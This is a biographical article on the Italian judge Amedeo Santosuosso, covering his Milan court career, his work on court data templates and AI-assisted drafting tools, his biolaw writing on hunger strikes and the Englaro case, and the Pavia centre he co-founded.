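# Amedeo Santosuosso: Milan judge, Pavia law teacher and co-founder of the European Centre for Law, Science and New Technologies

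## A judge in Milan, 1978 to 2019, and his work on court data

Amedeo Santosuosso (born 1950) is an Italian jurist who was a judge in Milan from 1978 to 2019 and taught law and science in Pavia from 2004. A prison hunger strike in 1981 drew him into health law, and he went on to write books on genetics, neuroscience and, in 2020, artificial intelligence. His work in the courts also led him towards artificial intelligence, since courts produce huge quantities of text and he spent two of his last years as a judge coordinating a project on their computer systems. According to *Santosuosso Amedeo*, his staff page at IUSS Pavia, the University School for Advanced Studies where he became a professor in 2022, his work is distinguished by its attention to how law regulates new technology and how that technology in turn changes law.

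Santosuosso took his law degree at the Federico II University in Naples in December 1972, with full marks and a thesis on good faith in contract theory. Information about his later career comes mostly from him. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2021), which he filed with IUSS Pavia when applying to teach there, lists his judicial offices with their years. The school's staff page gives the same start and end dates and the same two final presidencies, but he may well have supplied that text too.

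His first post, from 1978 to 1982, was at the Juvenile Court of Milan. Italian juvenile courts try people accused of committing offences before they turned eighteen, and also decide civil matters such as adoption and the removal of parental responsibility. Lay experts sit beside the career judges. He then spent twenty-two years on labour law, the longest stretch of his career. He began in the Pretura del Lavoro, a lower court where a single judge heard disputes over dismissals, pay and social security. Italy abolished these courts in the late 1990s and moved their cases to the ordinary first-instance court, the Tribunale. He sat in its labour chamber until 2004.

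That year he moved up to the Court of Appeal of Milan, the second-instance court for the Milan district. A party who loses at first instance can ask it to review both the facts and the law. The only further appeal is to the Court of Cassation in Rome, which reviews points of law. The Court of Appeal is divided into chambers (*sezioni*), each with its own president, and a panel of three judges decides each civil appeal. In a 2023 case between the Italian winter sports federation and the company Basicitalia, for example, the panel consisted of a president and two judges with the title *consigliere*. One of the two was the reporting judge, who studies the file and normally drafts the decision. Santosuosso was a *consigliere* in the Second Civil Chamber for ten years.

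He was president of the First Civil Chamber from 2014 until 28 February 2019. He also presided over the court's specialised business chamber, which he lists in his CV only under organisational skills, without dates. He writes that each chamber had ten judges, but does not say whether they were the same ten.

A 2012 decree created the business chambers by widening the remit of older intellectual property chambers. They hear patent, trade mark, copyright, company and competition cases. *Tutela dell'immagine* reports one example, a January 2014 ruling by the first-instance business chamber in Milan. The judge held that a person's right to their own image can extend to clothing, ornaments and make-up that bring that person to a viewer's mind. He also treated the business chamber as an internal division of the ordinary court, with no separate standing. Santosuosso led the counterpart chamber at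 the Court of Appeal, which hears appeals from the first-instance chamber.

A chamber president chairs panels, assigns files, schedules hearings and monitors the backlog. In *I progetti realizzati nel PON governance da università ed uffici giudiziari*, a review of university projects for the justice system, the magistrate Claudio Castelli (2025) describes a later plan for a management dashboard at the same court. Its designers at the Politecnico di Milano counted chamber presidents among the main users because they have to track how files are distributed across subjects and how long each kind takes.

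His CV lists none of the judgments he gave as president, and a short search found no published rulings or press reports naming him as head of the panel.

### Justech

From December 2015 to December 2017, while running his chamber, Santosuosso coordinated Justech, a Ministry of Justice pilot project on information technology in the courts. His two CVs differ on its scope. In the 2021 version, he describes an experiment to promote the computer system for criminal cases in Milan's judicial offices. He worked under a mandate from the presidency of the Court of Appeal, and his partners were the universities of Milan and Pavia and the ministry's IT directorate (DGSIA). The later biography at IUSS Pavia describes a national pilot meant to improve the use of information technology in criminal and civil courts.

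The accounts may differ partly in wording, since a ministry can sponsor a national pilot and run it in one city. The difference over civil cases is harder to explain. The narrower account seems safer because it names the partners and the place, and it fits the state of the courts at the time. Civil courts already had an electronic filing system, the Telematic Civil Process (PCT), which lawyers had been obliged to use for most filings since 2014, while criminal courts were years behind.

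It is unclear whether Justech made anything in the Milan courts work better in 2018. Neither CV gives a result, and no independent account or evaluation of the project has turned up. The project is fair evidence that the court trusted Santosuosso with its technology.

### From documents to data

After he left the bench, Santosuosso argued for more than better software. IUSS Pavia's page *Amedeo Santosuosso* lists a 2020 article, written with Giulia Pinotti, on the difficulty of annotating legal sources, in which people label passages so that a program can use them. In June 2021 he and Pinotti called for a justice system that is "digital by design" in a column. He made his fullest statement in *New-Generation Templates Facilitating the Shift from Documents to Data in the Italian Judiciary*, a chapter written with Stefano D'Ancona and Emanuela Furiosi for the workshop volume *Advances in Conceptual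 Modeling*, edited by Sales, Araújo and colleagues (2023).

Their starting point is that Italian courts have so far digitised paper. Judges type their judgments in a word processor and file them electronically, but the content and the way of composing it have not changed since the typewriter. A human reader can find the claimant's request on page three, but a program first has to identify which parts of the text are the request, the defence and the court's own reasoning. If the lawyer writes the request in a labelled field from the start, the program can go straight to it. They call the unlabelled text a document and the labelled text data.

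Santosuosso, D'Ancona and Furiosi took their model from the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Rule 74 of the court lays down what its judgments must contain, so they share a structure. Researchers who try to predict court decisions with machine learning have worked on these judgments repeatedly. The three wanted the same regularity in Italian civil cases, for lawyers' pleadings as well as judgments, and expected it to reduce, perhaps even remove, the need for experts to tag texts by hand. They knew of no earlier Italian study.

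The work was part of a European-funded justice ministry programme that paired universities with courts. Its north-western branch, Next Generation UPP, was named after the *ufficio per il processo*, an office of young graduates who support judges. The Università di Torino led the branch, with eleven other universities, including IUSS Pavia.

The group began on paper, collecting fifty first-instance judgments from several areas of civil law, chosen for their quality and interesting structure. They removed the legal content to leave only the structure, which reduced one seventeen-page judgment to a single page of section headings. They checked this structure against the Code of Civil Procedure, which sets the minimum contents of a judgment (Article 132), the writ of summons that opens a case (Article 163) and the defendant's answer (Article 167). Judges from the business chamber of the Milan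 Tribunale and from civil chambers in Monza took part, as did lawyers from several firms. The group then marked the source of the information in each section. The court's system already holds some of it and can fill it in automatically. Other parts come from the plaintiff's pleadings, the defendant's pleadings or the minutes of the hearings, and the judge has to write the rest.

The paper illustrates this with a bare scheme for a "Claim 1", which can be filled in with an invented dispute. A supplier sues a buyer for €20,000, the unpaid price of a machine. The supplier's lawyer opens the template for a writ of summons and, under Claim 1, writes a short abstract saying that the buyer took delivery in March and never paid, and a full statement of the legal grounds. The system keeps the abstract as a separate item that belongs to Claim 1. The buyer's lawyer opens the template for the answer and,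 in the matching place for the defence, writes another abstract saying that the machine never worked and that the buyer complained within a week.

When the judge opens the judgment template, the section on Claim 1 already contains both abstracts word for word, one introduced as the plaintiff's argument and the other as the defendant's. In the space after them, the judge writes the court's reasoning and grants or dismisses the claim. If there are several claims, the judge also decides what order to take them in. A court-appointed expert who examined the machine would have worked the same way, drawing on the parties' entries and adding the technical findings.

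So the judge records this information simply by drafting. Once the judge has finished, the claim, defence, reasoning and outcome are linked in a form that a program can search. The program could, for instance, find claims for an unpaid price where the defendant argued that the goods were faulty, and show how each one ended.

Lawyers who know that their abstract will pass unaltered into the judgment have every reason to write it as advocacy, a problem the paper does not discuss. The paper predicts clearer pleadings and a faithful side-by-side view of the two positions, and it may be right. But judges had to understand a dispute to retell it in their own words, and the template removes that exercise along with the tedious work.

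A second tool, the document builder, does the searching. A group under Silvana Castano at the University of Milan developed it to work with the templates. According to the project's own description, which Castelli reproduces in the first part of his review, the tool splits past judgments into the sections of the IUSS template and indexes them down to single sentences and paragraphs. The judge writes the reasoning in one area of the screen. In the other, the judge types a legal question in free text, or picks a subject and a concept, and gets a list of passages from earlier judgments that are close in meaning. The judge can open each passage in its original context, import it, quote it or rewrite it.

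The tool uses language models to measure how similar two texts are and does not write any text itself. The developers chose this so that the judge keeps control of the reasoning. They call this approach "human in the loop", meaning that a person must take part in the decision.

Old judgments are a difficulty because nobody wrote them to a template. Buffa and colleagues (2025) address this with JusBuild, another drafting tool for legal documents. It divides existing texts into sections using a statistical model that accounts for how neighbouring clauses depend on each other, and it can adapt to whatever template a jurisdiction adopts. A court with such a tool would not have to wait years to accumulate judgments written to a template.

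Santosuosso, D'Ancona and Furiosi write that the templates' sections on facts and on the parties' arguments would fill in almost automatically, but they report no trial with working judges and no figures for hours saved or errors. The fifty judgments also do not show whether ordinary ones would fit the scheme, because the group selected them partly for being good.

The paper acknowledges other obstacles. Italian judges are free to structure a judgment as they please and often merge sections that the template keeps separate. According to the paper, both judges and lawyers are still prejudiced against technology. The PCT would also need re-engineering before it could carry a case as a flow of data.

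That last step was up to the ministry, and the paper ended with a request that it try some of the templates within the PCT. The request had a legal basis in the recent reform of civil procedure, known as the Cartabia reform, which requires computerised templates for court documents. Under an implementing rule, the Minister of Justice defines these templates by decree after consulting the judges' and lawyers' governing councils.

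At the closing event of Next Generation UPP, Santosuosso had about five minutes to present the templates and the document builder, and Castano followed him. Castelli later listed the pair among the projects that seemed most worth spreading to other courts, but he harshly criticised how the ministry had run the programme. It lasted eighteen months, from March 2022 to September 2023, and had no national coordination, so many groups learned of each other's work only at the end. It also had no link with DGSIA, the directorate that had been a partner in Justech. Because the ministry had a monopoly on court software, no template could reach judges without DGSIA.

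Castelli mentions no court that uses the templates in live cases. Contini (2026), in *Governare l'IA nella giustizia italiana*, surveyed AI in Italian justice from 2020 to early 2026 and found many projects and a good deal of money but few tools that courts can use. One of those few is the ministry's database of lower-court judgments, but it has problems because the ministry masks the identities of the people in every judgment, whether or not the case calls for it.

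## The 1981 prison hunger strike and his work on health law

### San Vittore

Santosuosso had been a judge for three years when a dispute among his colleagues turned him towards medicine. He dates his start in biolaw, the legal study of questions about life, the body and medicine, to the autumn of 1981, when the dispute began. In *Storie di vita e di tecnica viste da un… cyborg!*, Santosuosso (2023) describes three young political activists who had spent a year on remand in Milan's San Vittore prison, on charges of belonging to illegal groups and of other crimes that involved no direct violence against people. They began a very long hunger strike over prison conditions, violence by the guards and the delay in their trial.

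Bobby Sands had died a few months earlier, on 5 May, after sixty-six days without food in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland. He was an IRA volunteer and a member of Parliament. According to Kalscheuer's *Bobby Sands and the 1981 Hunger Strike* (2024), he was trying to regain political status for himself and his fellow republican prisoners. The British authorities had not force-fed him, but the Italian government wanted the power to force-feed prisoners on hunger strike.

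Its bill, the Senato della Repubblica's *Modifica alle norme sull'ordinamento penitenziario di cui alla legge 26 luglio 1975* (1982), reached the Senate in January 1982. Prison staff would have to force-feed, under constant medical supervision, any prisoner who refused food and was in imminent danger of death. The justice minister would make the decision after hearing the prison service's chief medical inspector.

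In his covering report the minister, Clelio Darida, wrote that the public was divided. Some people held that the authorities had to step in, and might even commit a crime if they let a prisoner die. Others held that force-feeding was itself unlawful because it violated the person's right to decide. Darida sided with the first group. He thought the state had to save life even against the person's will, and that a minister who holds someone in custody must see to that person's needs.

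Darida's bill conflicted with the doctors' professional code, which followed the World Medical Association's 1975 Tokyo declaration and barred doctors from force-feeding a prisoner who understood the consequences of refusing. Darida read this to mean that doctors had a duty to intervene once the prisoner lost consciousness. But he chose danger of death as the trigger in his bill because it was easier to establish objectively, so doctors could have fed a prisoner who was still conscious and refusing. Parliament never passed the bill.

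The judges involved in the case were divided too. Santosuosso remembers heated meetings at the Milan courthouse and, in the evenings, in private homes. He sat in the Juvenile Court at the time and says he took part in the discussions but decided nothing. Drawing on political thinkers from Thomas Hobbes to John Stuart Mill, he was convinced that only the person concerned, and no public or private authority, has the power to decide about their own body and life. He therefore believed that force-feeding violated the prisoners' liberty and physical integrity.

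His fellow judges and some prosecutors did not think these ideas mattered so much. They worried about a person using their body as a weapon against the power of the state and the authority of the law. They had some reason to worry, since the strikers were protesting partly about their own trial, and a judge who released a starving defendant could seem to have given in. Santosuosso's principle settles whether anyone may force-feed a striker, but not how a judge should respond to the striker's demands.

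This is his own account, written more than forty years later, but the dispute is also on record elsewhere. According to Questione Giustizia's *Il caso Englaro, il cinismo di Stato, la Costituzione violata* (2009), the judge-run journal gave a special section to the San Vittore strike in its second issue of 1982. The section's title named the prisoners' moral freedom, the protection of life and the independence of the judge.

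Surprised by his colleagues, Santosuosso looked up the law. He was sure it had already settled the question of personal freedom in medical treatment and that he did not know the answer. He found only old theories, some of which treated the body and medicine as matters of morality, with no role for law.

That is a little too stark, because Article 32 of the 1948 Constitution already said that nobody can be made to undergo medical treatment unless a statute requires it, and that even a statute must respect the human person. But Italy lacked agreement on what this meant for a patient who refused to be kept alive. The constitutional lawyer Carlo Casonato (2008) supports him on this point in *Consenso e rifiuto delle cure in una recente sentenza della Cassazione*, finding that until 2007 Italy stood out for its uncertainty over whether the law recognised the principle of consent at all.

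### From bioethics to biolaw

In 1989 the neurologist Renato Boeri and other secular scholars founded the Consulta di bioetica, a private association. In 1990 the Italian government set up the National Bioethics Committee, which advises the prime minister's office. Santosuosso says people at first understood bioethics broadly, as a field where philosophers, lawyers and others could meet. The philosopher of law Uberto Scarpelli saw it that way, and the first edition of the American *Encyclopedia of Bioethics* (1978) devoted much space to legal entries.

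But bioethics was also a branch of ethics, and so of philosophy. Around 1990 lawyers began to want a separate name for their work on the same subjects, and they took *biodiritto* from the American "biolaw". Santosuosso calls this a migration. A multi-volume treatise on biolaw, edited by Stefano Rodotà and Paolo Zatti, made it formal from 2010. Santosuosso co-wrote two chapters of the first volume.

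For example, suppose a family asks a hospital to stop feeding an unconscious patient through a tube. A moral philosopher can ask whether stopping would be right, but a lawyer has to ask who may make the request, what evidence of the patient's wishes is enough, and whether the doctor who removes the tube commits a crime.

Santosuosso thinks biolaw has a boundary that moves with history and with what people come to care about. If biolaw means the law that concerns human beings as human beings, he reasons, then all law is biolaw. Patent law seems far from the subject until someone tries to patent a part of the human body.

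### Two books on treatment and freedom

His first book on these questions was *Libertà di cura e libertà di terapia* (1998), "Freedom of care and freedom of therapy". Its subtitle places medicine between scientific rationality and the subjectivity of the sick person. *Corpo e libertà* (2001), "Body and liberty", is a history of the subject "between law and science". It includes his 1996 essay on patients' rights and doctors' duties in euthanasia.

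He returned to the subject of that essay in a chapter written with Valentina Sellaroli for *La vita prima della fine*, edited by Galletti and Zullo (2008). They argue that medicine has long treated more than organic disease. Doctors perform some plastic surgery, fertility treatment and abortions partly for the patient's psychological health. Santosuosso and Sellaroli conclude that doctors therefore cannot ignore someone close to death who is suffering extremely and asks for help to die sooner.

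Such a doctor has a duty to relieve suffering, but the criminal law punishes anyone who helps a suicide or kills a consenting person. Santosuosso and Sellaroli argue that the doctor is protected by Article 51 of the Penal Code, which exempts people who act to fulfil a legal duty. This is the weakest part of their case, because the medical code forbids doctors to bring about a patient's death even at the patient's request, and it is hard to see where a legal duty to do so would come from. Their argument is much stronger for a patient who only wants treatment to stop.

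### The Englaro case

Eluana Englaro was twenty-one when a road accident on 18 January 1992 left her with severe brain damage. After a coma, she entered a vegetative state. She breathed unaided and her eyes opened, but she showed no sign of awareness. A tube through her nose supplied food and water. Doctors call a vegetative state permanent when they no longer expect any recovery, which for an adult with a head injury is after at least twelve months.

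Her father, Beppino Englaro, became her legal guardian. From January 1999 he asked the courts to let the feeding stop, because she had said she would not want to live like that. The Corte d'Appello di Milano's *Decreto 9 luglio 2008* (2008) recounts how judges turned him down in three sets of proceedings, for changing reasons. They held that the Constitution protected life absolutely, that the law was too unclear, that Eluana needed a special representative as well as her guardian, and that a guardian could not make such a personal choice. In December 2006 the appeal judges accepted that he could make the request, but found that her past remarks did not prove a firm wish to end treatment.

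In May 2006, after years of refusals to consider the request itself, Santosuosso and G. Turri published a commentary whose title referred to a "trench of inadmissibility". They argued against the idea that a guardian has no say in such personal matters, and his chapter with Sellaroli repeats the reasoning. On this reasoning, a guardian performs legal acts in a person's name, such as selling a house, but also has a power of care over the person's body and well-being, which includes refusing treatment. If nobody could exercise the right to refuse treatment for an unconscious patient, she would lose it, and the law would treat her as less than equal to a patient who can speak. The Milan appeal court had recognised the father's power of care in an earlier decision.

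The Court of Cassation overturned the 2006 refusal in its *Sentenza 16 ottobre 2007 n. 21748* (2007). It held that patients are free to refuse treatment at any stage of life, and that an adult does not lose this freedom by losing consciousness. The guardian must decide "with" the patient, not in her place or for her. A judge could authorise the end of feeding only on two conditions. The vegetative state had to be irreversible, with no medical basis for supposing even the slightest chance of regaining consciousness, and there had to be clear and convincing evidence that the request expressed the patient's own voice, as shown by her statements, personality, way of life and beliefs. If either condition was not met, the right to life prevailed.

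The case then went back to Milan. The finding that Eluana's condition was irreversible was already settled, because nobody had appealed against it. The judges heard her father at length on her convictions, and on 9 July 2008 they authorised an end to her feeding.

Santosuosso was not one of those judges. The Corte d'Appello di Milano names the panel as Giuseppe Patrone, presiding, Paolo Negri della Torre and Filippo Lamanna, who wrote the decision. They sat in the First Civil Chamber, which received the case under a fixed rule for allocating files. Santosuosso was in the Second Civil Chamber and became president of the First only in 2014. He had, however, commented in print on a case still open before his own court.

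#### His argument about certainty

His commentary of January 2008, "The will beyond consciousness", dealt with the Cassation ruling, and the chapter with Sellaroli refers to the commentary when discussing medical certainty. They write that the court's condition, taken literally, was one no scientist could meet, because a neurologist cannot swear that there is not "the slightest" chance of recovery. In 2007, for instance, researchers reported that electrodes implanted in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, had partly improved the mental abilities of one minimally conscious patient. The method would probably be useless in a vegetative state, but a careful scientist would not say that nothing similar could ever work.

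They propose that scientists should say what they have observed and how probable it is, much as one expects the sun to rise tomorrow. Judges should then base their decisions on what people can reasonably know today. Where uncertainty remains, the patient's own will settles the matter, because a person may refuse treatment without being certain of the outcome.

The point soon mattered in practice, because Milan's chief prosecutor appealed against the July decision on the ground that the judges had not established irreversibility objectively enough. But the Court of Cassation wanted proof of irreversibility as a safeguard separate from the patient's wishes, and the argument weakens that safeguard by letting those wishes make up for doubts about the prognosis.

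#### The case against him

Much of the opposition concerned the feeding tube. In September 2005 the Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica said that tube feeding does not become a medical act just because health staff start and monitor it. If it is ordinary care, like washing a patient, a doctor has to provide it. The Court of Cassation disagreed, calling tube feeding a treatment that rests on scientific knowledge, is started by doctors and uses specially prepared compounds (quoted in Tomasi 2014). Santosuosso and Sellaroli thought the label mattered less than both sides supposed because, they argue, the Constitution lets a patient refuse any intrusion on the body, whatever others call it.

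The lawyer Luciano Eusebi makes a broader objection in the same book. Medicine exists to protect health and relieve suffering, he writes, and no legal relationship aimed at another person's death can be valid. Neither doctors nor judges should ask whether a life is worth living, a question that has led to atrocities. A doctor may give up treatment whose burdens outweigh its benefits, but has to justify this with reasons that others can share, and cannot rely on the patient's will alone. Even a dying patient is owed the food and water that the body can still absorb. Eusebi also doubts that a representative's choice alone could settle decisions on which the life of a child or a mentally ill patient depends.

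Santosuosso and Sellaroli answer that the right to life protects people against attacks by others, including the state. They add that the person who holds the right may choose not to use it, because otherwise it would become a duty to live. They agree that the state must not decide which lives are worth living, and conclude that only the patient can. They concede that remarks made in good health are not full informed consent, but Eluana had left no written instructions, and her remarks were the only wishes anyone could trace to her.

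This is a better answer to Eusebi's fear that officials will judge the value of a life than to his doubt about representatives. It depends on how honestly a guardian reports the patient's views and how rigorously a judge tests them. It is little help for a patient who has never been able to form such views.

#### How the case ended

After the court gave its permission, the two houses of Parliament voted on 31 July and 1 August 2008 to challenge the rulings before the Constitutional Court, on the ground that judges had taken over Parliament's role (Rossi, 2008). The Constitutional Court ruled the challenges inadmissible that October, according to l'Unità (2009). Lombardy's regional government refused to name a hospital that would carry out the decision. In December the Ministero del lavoro, della salute e delle politiche sociali (2008) issued a directive that quoted the view that carers have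 an ethical duty to feed such patients as long as their bodies can absorb food.

Eluana Englaro died in Udine, outside Lombardy, on 9 February 2009. Santosuosso published two more articles that year, one on how the case ended and one offering general reflections.

### Ministries and Parliament

Santosuosso also advised the health ministry and spoke to parliamentary committees, according to the CV he filed in 2021. The ministry appointed him to a study group on artificial feeding and hydration in permanent vegetative states in March 2000, and to another on transplants from living donors in March 2001. In December 2006, the month of the last Milan refusal in the Englaro case, he joined a ministerial commission on end-of-life decisions. In June 2009, six months after the ministry issued its directive on feeding, it appointed him to a commission on frozen embryos held in fertility clinics.

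Santosuosso can't safely be credited with the expert report on the vegetative state that the Milan judges relied on heavily in 2008. The report was by a working group that the ministry had set up by a decree of 20 October 2000. In a debate at the Camera dei deputati, a junior health minister referred to the "Oleari commission", which the minister Umberto Veronesi had created that year. According to his CV, Santosuosso was appointed to a group seven months before the decree, so it may have been a different group, or the date in the CV may be wrong.

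On 24 October 2006 he spoke to the Senate's health committee about advance directives, the instructions people leave for when they can no longer decide. The committee had approved a unified bill on the subject in the previous Parliament, as Sergio Fucci notes in his doctoral thesis, and senators had since presented new ones. According to Santosuosso's CV, the Senate printed his contribution in March 2007. On 18 April 2016 he spoke to the social affairs committee of the Chamber of Deputies about bills on consent and advance directives, and on 4 June 2019 to its justice and social affairs committees about euthanasia.

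The CV lists the subjects of these hearings but not his recommendations. He published his view of such a law in the chapter with Sellaroli, where they argued that the Constitution and international conventions already contained much of what it would include, and that Italian judges could apply those rules without waiting for Parliament.

Nine years later, Parliament passed Law 219 of 22 December 2017. It requires free and informed consent for treatment, and patients can withdraw that consent even when death will follow. It classifies artificial feeding and hydration as health treatments, and the *Glossario*, a patient guide from ASUIT, the Trento health service, repeats this classification. Under the law, a doctor who respects a refusal faces no civil or criminal liability.

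Under the same law, adults can record their wishes in advance and name a trusted person to speak for them. Doctors must follow these instructions unless they are clearly unsuitable, do not match the patient's condition, or predate a treatment that offers a real chance of improvement. Even then the doctor needs the trusted person's agreement, and a judge settles any disagreement.

Most of this agrees with what Santosuosso had argued since the 1990s, though the CV doesn't show that he influenced the text. Eluana Englaro's case would still not have been simple under the law, because advance instructions must take a set form, such as a notarial deed or a signed paper handed in at the registry office, and she had only talked to family and friends. Her guardian could have refused the feeding on her behalf, but the case would have gone to a judge if the doctors had objected.

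The law also left assisted suicide a crime. When Santosuosso spoke about euthanasia in June 2019, the Constitutional Court had given Parliament until September to act. Parliament did not, so the court ruled that helping someone to die is not punishable under certain conditions. The person must be able to decide freely, have an irreversible illness that causes suffering they find intolerable, and depend on life-sustaining treatment. The Comitato Nazionale per la Bioetica (2024) described this as a balance between self-determination and the protection of life. Santosuosso and Sellaroli had rejected that kind of balancing in 2008, when they argued that the patient's will comes first and other rights deserve only careful consideration.

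## Teaching at Pavia and the European Centre for Law, Science and New Technologies

### Judges and biologists

The Milan judges who ruled on Eluana Englaro in 2008 had to rely on doctors to tell them whether she could ever regain consciousness. By then Santosuosso had spent several years bringing judges and scientists together, because he thought courts were deciding more and more scientific questions without understanding the science. His main partner was Carlo Alberto Redi, who directed the developmental biology laboratory at the University of Pavia.

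In 2002 judges attended a residential course in Pavia on current problems in biology and what they meant for the courts. Santosuosso and Redi edited the resulting book, *I giudici davanti alla genetica* ("Judges faced with genetics"), with the biologists Silvia Garagna and Maurizio Zuccotti. The organisers planned a second Pavia meeting for June 2003, with judges and scientists from across Europe and guests from the United States, Canada, Australia and Africa.

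*Science, Law and the Courts in Europe* (2004) probably came out of that second meeting, though no source confirms it. Not all its contributors were judges or biologists. Jasanoff (2004), a scholar of science and society, wrote in *The Epistemic Discretion of Judges and Daubert's Legacy* about a 1993 American ruling that made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable scientific evidence out of court. Jacopini (2004), in *Relationship between Science and Society*, asked whether genetic counselling could be a model for an alliance between the two.

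In their July 2003 commentary *The need for scientists and judges to work together*, Santosuosso and Redi set out the problem with an Italian example. In the late 1990s a doctor named Di Bella treated many cancer patients with a therapy of his own, and the national health service refused to pay for it. The health minister set up a committee that prepared a clinical trial, which left some patients out. The Constitutional Court held that excluding them violated their right to health.

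Santosuosso and Redi thought the court had misunderstood what a clinical trial is. Researchers have to select patients according to the hypothesis they are testing, and until the trial ends nobody knows whether the people inside it or outside it are better off. This is a good objection if the court wanted researchers to admit everyone, but a weaker one if it meant only that patients outside the trial should get the drugs on the same terms, since that doesn't change the trial's design.

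Genetics raised a harder problem. It unsettled the legal idea of an individual, because a person's genetic data are partly also those of parents, children and siblings. In 1999 the Italian privacy authority allowed a hospital to disclose a father's data to his daughter, against his will, because she was deciding whether to have children. In 1996 a New Jersey court heard the case of a woman with colon cancer who discovered that her late father had the same hereditary condition and sued his doctor for not warning her. The court held that doctors have a duty to warn people they know to be at risk of avoidable genetic harm.

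According to Santosuosso and Redi, judges in such cases found no existing rule and reasoned from broad principles such as personal liberty. They argued that such a decision can be useful in another country if the other case poses the same problem, no specific local rule governs it, and the other legal system recognises the same principle. They believed that judges in many countries had already arrived at similar rules on informed consent, mostly without knowing of one another's work. They called the result a universal judge-made law.

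This may overstate how far the judges agreed. In the Englaro case, courts in Milan were still refusing to let a guardian end treatment years after Santosuosso and Redi wrote. But the two men's practical proposal, that judges learn some science and read foreign rulings, did not depend on a universal law. They were setting up a European Network for Life Sciences, Health and the Courts to run courses for judges and help courts find scientific information. Its provisional headquarters were Redi's laboratory and the Collegio Ghislieri, a historic college in Pavia.

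The Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura (2004), the governing body of Italian judges, held a course in Bertinoro that December, and its programme gives an idea of the method. Santosuosso appeared alongside the medical geneticist Francesco Cucca. In a "legal laboratory", the judges discussed a 2003 Icelandic Supreme Court case in which a woman had objected to the transfer of her late father's medical records to a national database. They then discussed related cases, including one on whether a relative can inherit stem cells. Another laboratory the next morning covered DNA fingerprinting.

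### The centre at Pavia

The European Centre for Law, Science and New Technologies (ECLT) opened in 2004. The University of Pavia's *ECLT (European Center for Law, Science and New Technologies)* traces it to earlier work by Santosuosso and Redi, in collaboration with Garagna and the jurists Andrea Belvedere and Sergio Seminara. Santosuosso calls himself one of the founders and, in his 2021 CV, also claims to have been its main promoter and organiser.

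The ECLT was an interdepartmental research centre, a type of centre Pavia uses for long-term projects shared by research groups in different departments, with outside support where available. Its administrative seat was in the biology department. Santosuosso was president until 2015 and then scientific director. Garagna later became president. In 2015 the ECLT also began to work with the university's Centre for Health Technologies, where it was responsible for legal and ethical questions.

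In his CV, Santosuosso says he helped raise and manage more than €500,000 for the centre. No published accounts confirm the figure. Spread evenly over the seventeen years to 2021, the money comes to about €30,000 a year, roughly enough for one junior researcher. The centre therefore depended heavily on people whom other institutions paid, including Santosuosso, who was a full-time judge until 2019.

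### The ALST archive

Judges in different countries might be reaching similar decisions without knowing it, so the ECLT set up an online archive to help them find one another's rulings. The Multilanguage Archive on the Law of Science and New Technologies (ALST) was based on an idea of Santosuosso's. An earlier version was called IBLARC.

Santosuosso (2011) gives the theory behind it in *The disaggregation of law into elementary particles and the interactions among them*. In a traditional legal code, each rule has a fixed place in a clear hierarchy. He thinks rules now also operate outside the code. For example, a court may give a national rule a new meaning by reading it together with a European treaty or a foreign judgment. He calls these separable pieces of law "elementary legal particles". IUSS Pavia's biography of him uses a similar image, a "molecular vision of law".

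In the archive, a particle was a single court decision or piece of legislation. Editors stored its full text in the original language and attached a file card in English. They also indexed it with keywords from legal and scientific classifications, so users could search in English or a national language.

The archive then linked the particles in three ways. Editors made *strong* links by hand between closely related texts when entering them. The software made *weak* links between texts with the same keywords. *Dynamic* links changed according to how people used the archive.

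Suppose an editor entered the Italian and New Jersey decisions on hereditary disease. The Italian text would stay in Italian, but an American lawyer could find it through its English card. If both cards had a keyword for disclosure to relatives, the software would link them, and an editor who thought the cases similar enough could add a strong link. If users often consulted both decisions with a third text on insurance, a dynamic link to that text might also appear.

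None of these links made a foreign decision binding. Santosuosso says the archive indicated "a conceptual possibility rather than a mandatory connection". That limit is sensible, but it leaves much of the judge's problem unsolved, because a judge must know which rule prevails as well as which rules are similar. Santosuosso quotes the American chief justice's objection that looking to foreign law for support is like picking out one's friends in a crowd. A broad archive can make such selective use harder by showing unwelcome decisions beside welcome ones, but only if its editors include both.

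The archive was nominated in the Innovating Justice competition in 2013, and Santosuosso says it was also recognized when he was nominated for a World Technology Award in 2014. No figures for its documents or users have been found, so it is hard to tell whether any court found it useful.

### From genes to brains and computers

By 2009 the centre was moving into neuroscience. That year Santosuosso edited *Le neuroscienze e il diritto* ("Neuroscience and the law") and, with Barbara Bottalico, published an article on neuroscience, accountability and the boundaries of the individual. Like genetics, neuroscience raised questions about an established legal idea. Criminal law holds people responsible if they could understand and control what they did, and lawyers had begun to offer evidence about the brain to show whether defendants could. Santosuosso and Bottalico later wrote about such evidence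 in Italian criminal trials and asked whether it amounted to a revolution in the insanity defence.

In 2010 he helped found the European Association for Neuroscience and Law, and he was its president until 2016. He calls himself its "founder" in his CV, but a biography from Freedom of Research places him "among the founders". From 2012 the association and the University of Pavia ran a winter school on law and neuroscience. The European Commission helped fund the first three years through its Erasmus programme, and the university funded it after that.

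A shortage of money was part of the reason for the turn to legal technology. In their introduction to *The Challenge of Innovation in Law* (2015), Goodenough, Santosuosso and Tomasi describe a two-year project on how science and technology could improve lawmaking, funded by the Cariplo Foundation in Milan. Oliver Goodenough, a professor at Vermont Law School, coordinated it with Santosuosso. They had planned to recruit two researchers and to use the ALST archive to test theories about legal institutions. They received only about a fifth of the planned budget, for reasons they attribute to neither the foundation nor the centre.

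They could not pay the young researchers around the centre to start new work, so they asked them instead to look at innovation in law from within their existing fields. The resulting book covers genome sequencing in newborns, neuroscience-based lie detection, synthetic biology and robotics.

They also started a course for law students, Innovating Legal Studies and Practice, with the help of the Milan courts. Law clerks from the Court of Appeal, where Santosuosso was by then a chamber president, tutored the students. Goodenough and colleagues call it the first course of its kind in Italy and the European Union, but they do not compare it with others.

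The University of Pavia's advertisement for the February 2017 round, *Innovating Legal Studies and Practice* (2016), asked law students whether they were afraid for their professional future and convinced that law was "naturally non-technological". By 2019 the course had become a winter school called Technological Innovation and Law (TIL), partly funded by a local bank, the Banca del Monte. According to BioDiritto's *2019 LAW & TECH ECLT PRIZE for two unpublished research projects* (2019), the centre also offered a prize for two unpublished research projects on technological innovation, artificial intelligence and law. The winners could present their work at the 2020 school.

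The 2021 school combined the older and newer subjects. Summer Schools in Europe's *Human Brain-AI-Law* describes a four-day course on how the brain works, how engineers design AI tools and how those tools affect people. The course also covered blockchain, smart contracts and document builders like the one the Milan group later developed for judges. In February 2023 the centre added climate change. Summer Schools in Europe's *Climate Change Challenge for Law, Human Brain and AI* (2023) lists a fee of €400, waived for the first four master's students to register.

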